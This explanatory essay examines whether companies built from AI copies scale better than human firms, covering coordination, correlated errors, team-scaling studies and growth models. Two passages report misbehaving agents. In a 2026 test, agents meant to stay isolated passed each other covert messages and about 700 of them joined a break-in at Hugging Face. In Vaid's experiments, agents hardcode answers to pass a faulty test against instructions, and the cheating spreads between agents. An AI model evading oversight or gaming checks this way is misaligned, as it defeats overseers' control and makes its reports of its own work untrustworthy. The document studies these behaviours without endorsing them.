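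This explains why a medium-sized company would buy the service, but a conglomerate with 200 divisions could spread the cost just as widely. Klein and Wieczorek also think large firms adapt slowly because they have to change so many connected systems at once. This is a better argument against giant firms. Their prediction also depends on companies being able to check their suppliers' work cheaply. A job split among twenty agents needs 190 checks if every pair of results has to agree, so they don't expect the arrangement to work for things like bank settlement. Even where it works, they expect a few huge companies to run the systems that distribute the jobs. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds software for this kind of market.

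Copies of one AI can share all their notes inside a firm. They lose this advantage in a market, where an agent buying for a client has reason to hide the highest price the client would pay. This favors large firms, at least for work that requires sharing a lot of context. But profits and losses are a fairly reliable measure of whether a business is any good. Patel also takes this point from Branwen, and it is why he doubts that one company would take over the economy. A firm with no competitors could keep refining its internal plans long after they had stopped matching what customers want.

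The early data are inconclusive. Imas and colleagues cite research in which startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups. But that figure leaves out AI agents. If each employee directs a hundred of them, these startups may already be larger organizations than their competitors.

### The same blind spots

A company that copies its best worker a million times also copies that worker's mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier formula for averaging implies that a million copies are no more accurate than 1.25 independent workers.

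Imas and colleagues show how a mixed team of people could outperform copies of an AI that is better than any one of them. Their coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and their writers score the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores on the two tasks, so a low score on either pulls it down sharply. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both tasks and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 on both would be more than twice as competent as any of these people, but any number of copies would still have a competence of 4. If the two teams coordinated equally well, the human team would produce 25% more per worker.

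A company can copy more than one model, though. It could train an AI coder and an AI writer and run half a million of each. Klein and Wieczorek mention research in which training one model on very different tasks made it worse at some of them, so specialists may be better anyway. But models that differ enough to catch each other's mistakes may also be less able to share their internal states, the ability that was supposed to make them good at coordinating.

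Instant sharing also has a drawback. In March's simulation, organizations ended up knowing less when their members learned quickly from the official view, because minority opinions disappeared too soon. Patel's company, in which every copy immediately learns what the others know, is an extreme case of this. Its managers could deliberately keep some copies ignorant of the official view, as a human company can hire outsiders, but they would have to resist the temptation to update those copies.

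### Copies that grow apart

Robin Hanson objected to Shulman's argument in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* because copies are identical only at the start. If one copy spends a year designing engines and another spends it selling them, there may be no easy way to merge the two into one mind that is good at both. Their aims may also drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive.

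Shulman proposed letting each copy work for only a short time, then replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. This prevents drift but discards what the copy learned. If a copy works for 40 hours before being deleted and spends the first ten reading about its project, a quarter of its working time goes to preparation. The company can avoid repeating this preparation by saving the copy after those ten hours and starting later copies from that point. But the more experience it saves, the more it relies on a loyalty test done before that experience.

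Hanson also pointed out that workers can share all their values and still coordinate badly. For example, two drivers who both want to avoid a crash have to agree on which side of the road to use. He concluded that copying might make organizations somewhat larger but gave no reason to expect a worldwide one. Property, contracts and trade already provide many of the gains from cooperation, and copies of different workers could use them too.

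AIs can also coordinate well on something their owners don't want. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 that was supposed to keep about 1,200 AI agents apart. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, wrote about 70,000 of them, and came to share false beliefs about how their work was graded. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A human conspiracy of that size would probably have leaked. The incident suggests that removing private aims makes a company safer only if the aim its workers share is the right one.

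### Computers, experiments and customers

Even a perfectly loyal and well-coordinated staff of AI copies needs computers to run on. Suppose a copy earns its company $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run. Every company will want more copies, which raises the price of computing and lowers what each copy earns. Shulman expected this to continue until a copy cost as much to run as it earned. After that, adding more of the same workers gains a company nothing, and it can grow faster than its rivals only by having better ones.

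Research also has to wait for experiments to finish. If developing a drug takes six months of thinking and four years of trials, instant thinking would shorten the process from four and a half years to four. An AI firm could run many more projects at once and might choose better trials, so it would develop more drugs per year. But it would still have to wait four years for the results of one trial before using them to design the next. Software development involves much less waiting, though training and testing a large AI model also takes time.

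Customers are the remaining limit. One reader of Patel's essay objected that when a company replaces its engineers with AI, it also removes some of the people who buy things. Total demand would not necessarily fall, because the owners of the AIs would have more to spend, but the owners may not want the same products. If output grew a thousandfold, companies would also have to find buyers for all of it.

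### Why a giant firm is not yet an explosion

Suppose a company spends all its income on more copies, while the price of its product and the cost of computing stay the same. In the Imas model, a large firm's output is roughly proportional to m^y, so the number of copies grows according to

dm/dt = c·m^y

This is the growth equation again, with k equal to y. So the threshold above which one firm can take over a large market is also the threshold above which its growth speeds up. At y = 1.05, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before, and after a millionfold increase, a doubling takes half as long as it did at the start. By then the firm would almost certainly have lowered the price of its product or raised the price of computers, either of which reduces k.

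Even if prices held, the company would grow without its workers getting cleverer. As with people, the extra workers would help much more with testing chemical compounds than with choosing a strategy. Spending more doesn't necessarily buy much better workers either. MIT IDE (2026), a digital economy research group, describes a study in which, past a certain point, spending more on training gives a model only a narrow advantage over models with far smaller budgets. Better chips and algorithms also help small developers.

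Shulman distinguished gains that happen once from gains that build on each other. Starting every task with a worker at its best might triple output, but only once, which raises c in the growth equation without changing k. He thought it mattered more that a company could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that did best, and start the next round from it.

Suppose the abilities of the copies in each round have a standard deviation of 1% of the average. The best of a thousand copies will then be about 3.2% better than average. At one round a week, ability doubles every 22 weeks, which would be remarkably fast for any human organization. With a million copies per round, the best is about 4.9% better and ability doubles every 15 weeks, so a thousand times as many workers make progress only about one and a half times as fast.

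This process is still exponential, since each round adds the same percentage. It becomes an intelligence explosion only if better workers also find bigger improvements or finish the rounds sooner. They might, because a smarter AI should have better ideas about what to teach the next one. But the company also has to find out which copy did best. That may take minutes for a programming task, but it can take years for a business strategy, no matter how many copies the company runs.

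## Do teams of AI agents scale better than teams of people?

A company that can run a thousand copies of its best worker still has to get useful work out of all of them. Researchers have begun measuring how much each extra AI agent adds, mostly with small teams and older models. So far, agents working on the same problem seem to get in each other's way about as much as people do, but a team can finish much sooner than one agent.

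### One agent or four?

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison. The study tested single agents and teams of up to four on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately, and in others they debated, took instructions from a lead agent, or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of task, model and team structure.

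*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports average results for teams of AI agents and for single agents. A team got no more total computing power than a single agent, much as if four people working ten hours each were compared with one person working forty.

| Task | One agent succeeds | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
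| Financial analysis | 35% of the time | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means the success rate in financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%. The average change across all the tasks and structures was close to zero.

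Financial analysis, like designing an airliner, is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third works out how the merger affects operations. Planning in Minecraft is hard to divide, as playing Go is. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages to each other used up computing power they needed for the task.

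Stronger models gained less from teamwork. If an agent already succeeds 80% of the time, its teammates can fix at most the remaining 20%, but coordinating with them takes as much work as before. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents was unlikely to help. That threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the test cases, which came from the software and command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule, not a universal principle, and the office tasks in the table are a partial exception.

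Under this rule, teams of AI agents can remain useful as models improve. A better model succeeds more often on today's tasks, but people then give it harder ones, where its success rate starts below 45% again.

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a lead agent checked their work. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that errors caused. But teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

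A Stanford group got a similar result on multi-step reasoning problems. A single agent almost always did at least as well as a team with the same computing power, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The researchers' explanation is that every handoff can lose information, as in Williamson's model of hierarchies. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input text, because splitting up the work helped the agents find what was relevant.

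### What a hundred agents are worth

A company in a hurry may not care whether a team uses more computing power. Toby Ord takes this into account in his September 2026 essay *Swarm Scaling*, quoted at length in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026). He treats a swarm, a large team of agents working in parallel, as another way to apply more computing power to a problem. He estimates that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as having one agent think three to five times as much.

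That corresponds to a scaling exponent γ of about 0.48 to 0.70, meaning that m agents working for an hour each achieve as much as one agent would in m^γ hours. To match one agent's results, they need m^(1−γ) times as much computing power in total.

| Agents | Worth one agent working for | Computing power to match one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 to 2.6 times as long | 1.5 to 2.1 times as much |
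| 10 | 3 to 5 times as long | 2 to 3.3 times as much |
| 100 | 9 to 25 times as long | 4 to 11 times as much |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 times as long | 8 to 37 times as much |

A hundred agents waste between three-quarters and nine-tenths of their effort, but they can finish a month's work in one to three and a half days. The speed may be well worth the money if a competitor is working on the same thing or other people are waiting for the result. In Ord's example, a team of four used about twice as much computing power as a single agent and could in theory finish in half the time.

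These exponents look bad compared with West's estimate of 0.9 for companies, which implies that a company with a hundred times as many employees would sell about 63 times as much. But companies mostly grow by doing more separate jobs, such as running more shops, while Ord's agents all work on one task. If a company had a hundred copies of an agent each answer a different customer, they would answer nearly a hundred times as many customers as one copy.

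It is fairer to compare swarms of AI agents with people researching the same problem. Economists say that such researchers step on each other's toes, and Clark writes that swarms behave much like human teams in this respect. This disappointed Ord, who had hoped that the exponent for AI would be lower, making an intelligence explosion less likely.

To see why the comparison matters, we can add γ to the earlier equation for research:

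dI/dt = c·R^γ·I^(1−β)

For computer chips, β was 0.2 if doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. Suppose instead that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so γ is 0.6. Then the extra researchers added less than their number suggests, so the difficulty of finding new ideas must have risen more slowly, with a β of only 0.12. Now suppose AI copies replace the researchers, and their number doubles whenever the technology's ability doubles. The growth exponent k is then 1 − 0.12 + γ, where γ is now the exponent for AI.

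If AI teams scale as well as human ones, k is 1.48 and progress explodes, but if their γ is only 0.1, k falls to 0.98, which is too low for an explosion. AI teams would therefore have to scale far worse than human teams to prevent an explosion in chips, and Ord's estimate suggests they don't scale that badly. But chips are an unusually easy case. With the figure for the whole American economy, k stays below 1 even if AI teams scale perfectly. The calculation also ignores the computing power that research needs for experiments.

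### Thirty agents with one opinion

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, named after the rope-pulling experiments, measured how similar the answers of AI agents are. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, a team of N agents is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent agents. This is the earlier result about averages in another form, and with a fixed ρ it has the same ceiling of 1/ρ.

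In one study, teams of up to 30 AI agents had three rounds to answer each question. The agents answered alone in the first round and saw each other's answers before the second and third. Thirty agents gave about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions, and about as much as 1.8 on math problems.

To find out what the discussion contributed, Bertalanič and Fortuna had other agents reconsider their own answers without seeing any others. On the math problems, thirty of these agents were equivalent to about six independent ones, and they were about as accurate as the agents who debated. Showing agents answers to unrelated questions also worked about as well. Most of the benefit of debate therefore seems to come from agents reconsidering their own answers.

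Even without discussion, the value of a team grew slowly, roughly with the fourth root of its size. If that continued, ten thousand agents would be worth about thirty independent ones. That is a long extrapolation from thirty agents, and most of the models were small. Low variety also does no harm when the agents agree on the right answer, but the teams had a similar ceiling when the researchers looked only at whether agents were right or wrong at the same time.

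Mixing three different models in one team was the only change that raised the team's maximum performance. Changing how many other agents each agent heard from, or for how many rounds, didn't help. This is a good reason for a company to run copies of more than one model, at least for questions that don't divide into parts.

### Ten thousand agents and a famous problem

In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) interviewed the OpenAI researcher about a much larger team. OpenAI had run about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Patel estimated that this was as much thinking as one person could do in 4,000 years, according to 许's article *88小时抵一个人思考4000年* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

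Brown gave the teamwork at most 10% of the credit and said the success came mainly from OpenAI's very strong general model. The agents divided up the work, checked it and formed a hierarchy without being told how, but they also repeated each other's work and lost information when they communicated. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that swarms will bring dramatic gains in ability.

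Brown's 10% is a judgment, since nobody has published what one agent could have done on the same problem. It could be right even if the additional agents made the work much faster. If Ord's exponents held for 10,000 agents, a single agent would have needed between ten months and six years to do the same work. A strong model may make a problem solvable, while the size of the team determines whether solving it takes a week or several years.

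Mathematics also suits large teams well, because the work is mostly thinking and the agents can check a proof. Brown expects AI research to speed up less, because the agents have to wait for experiments.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent has no career to protect, but it may still pursue a good grade instead of what its employer wanted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how this behavior spreads, with about 20,000 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model.

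The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the problem. An agent could also cheat by writing code that recognized the test and gave the expected answer, though the instructions forbade this.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read what its teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

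In one experiment, 34% of agents who saw earlier cheats still cheated, even though an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats. The rejected code showed them how to pass the faulty test, so they may have learned a method as well as a norm. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted it.

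Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. The networks used only two programming problems, and on one of them only the planted cheaters cheated.

Whether agents cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But an earlier study that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so it is too early to conclude that one company has solved the problem.

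Unlike a human company, a company of AI copies could replace each worker with a fresh copy after a short task, as Shulman suggests. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Replacing copies could therefore stop some bad habits from spreading, as long as the cheats don't stay in a record that every new copy reads.

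### Agents that learn to work together

Most of these measurements use models that weren't trained to work in the teams the researchers designed. That may be like judging the potential of human organizations by putting strangers in a room. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to have to design organizations for their agents, much as they build companies, but now thinks AI can learn to organize work by itself.

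Some early evidence suggests that training helps. *Agent swarm*, a guide by the software company Doubleword, cites a February 2026 report by the Chinese AI company Moonshot, which trained a lead agent to split up a task and hand out the parts. Its swarm finished 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and scored 17.8 percentage points higher on a test of web research. The gain in score is much larger than the best team's gain on web research in the study by Kim and colleagues, but the tests were different, and swarms usually use more computing power in total.

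Newer models also seem to do well on work that divides easily. Anthropic had a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents search software for security flaws and review each other's findings. The team found 266 flaws, and kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate for a long time. Anthropic also tried agents that worked independently, but directed them to a limited set of places, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much coordination helped. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* mentions a case where having agents work in parallel cut the time for complicated research questions by up to 90%.

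Training agents for teamwork has its own problems. Imas and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing up the work. This is a kind of competency trap, because working alone gives each agent decent results from the start, while cooperation helps only once the others have learned it too.

Companies' staffing gives only indirect evidence about teamwork between agents. The AI-based startups with 25% fewer employees might have good teams of agents, or their employees might have better tools. Imas and colleagues favor the view that today's AI is competent but still coordinates poorly. They point out that AI has had no big effects on employment or market structure, and that demand for experienced managers is steady or rising.

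### How many researchers can work at once?

Ord's exponent implies that more agents always help, even if each one adds less than the last. The economist Phil Trammell thinks this can't be true of research. A company that builds a second copy of a factory makes twice as many goods, but a company that hires a second research team to do the same work as the first learns almost nothing new. More researchers help only if the company can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results.

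*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. So at any moment there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use. A company can raise this limit with what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once, or better software for managing teams of agents.

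Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers and their number quadruples every year. Its tools let up to 10,000 of them work usefully at once, and that limit doubles every year. For a little over three years the limit makes no difference. After that, the number of researchers the company can use only doubles each year, no matter how many it can run.

Whether automated research leads to an explosion then depends on how fast the limit rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases.

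| Parallelization technology improves | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | The usual prediction holds, including an explosion if the usual model predicts one |
| More slowly than that, but faster than the technology being researched | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

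We can't easily tell from history which case applies. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers rather than of ways to use them, so the limit on how many can be put to use has rarely mattered. It could start to matter when AI makes researchers plentiful. Small experiments are also little help, because a team of four or thirty agents may be far below the limit.

Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to raise the limit a lot, at least once, because copies of an AI are much easier to train and coordinate than people. The copies also presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Today they think too much alike, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can change an AI more easily than a person, so Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones.

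He proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. They could then see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

Giving each team the same amount of time only partly separates the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, because a larger team gets further in that time and so reaches the harder ideas sooner. Measuring how long each team takes to reach the same result would help. If a hundred agents took a tenth as long as one agent, but a thousand were no faster than a hundred, the limit for that problem and those tools would be around a hundred agents.
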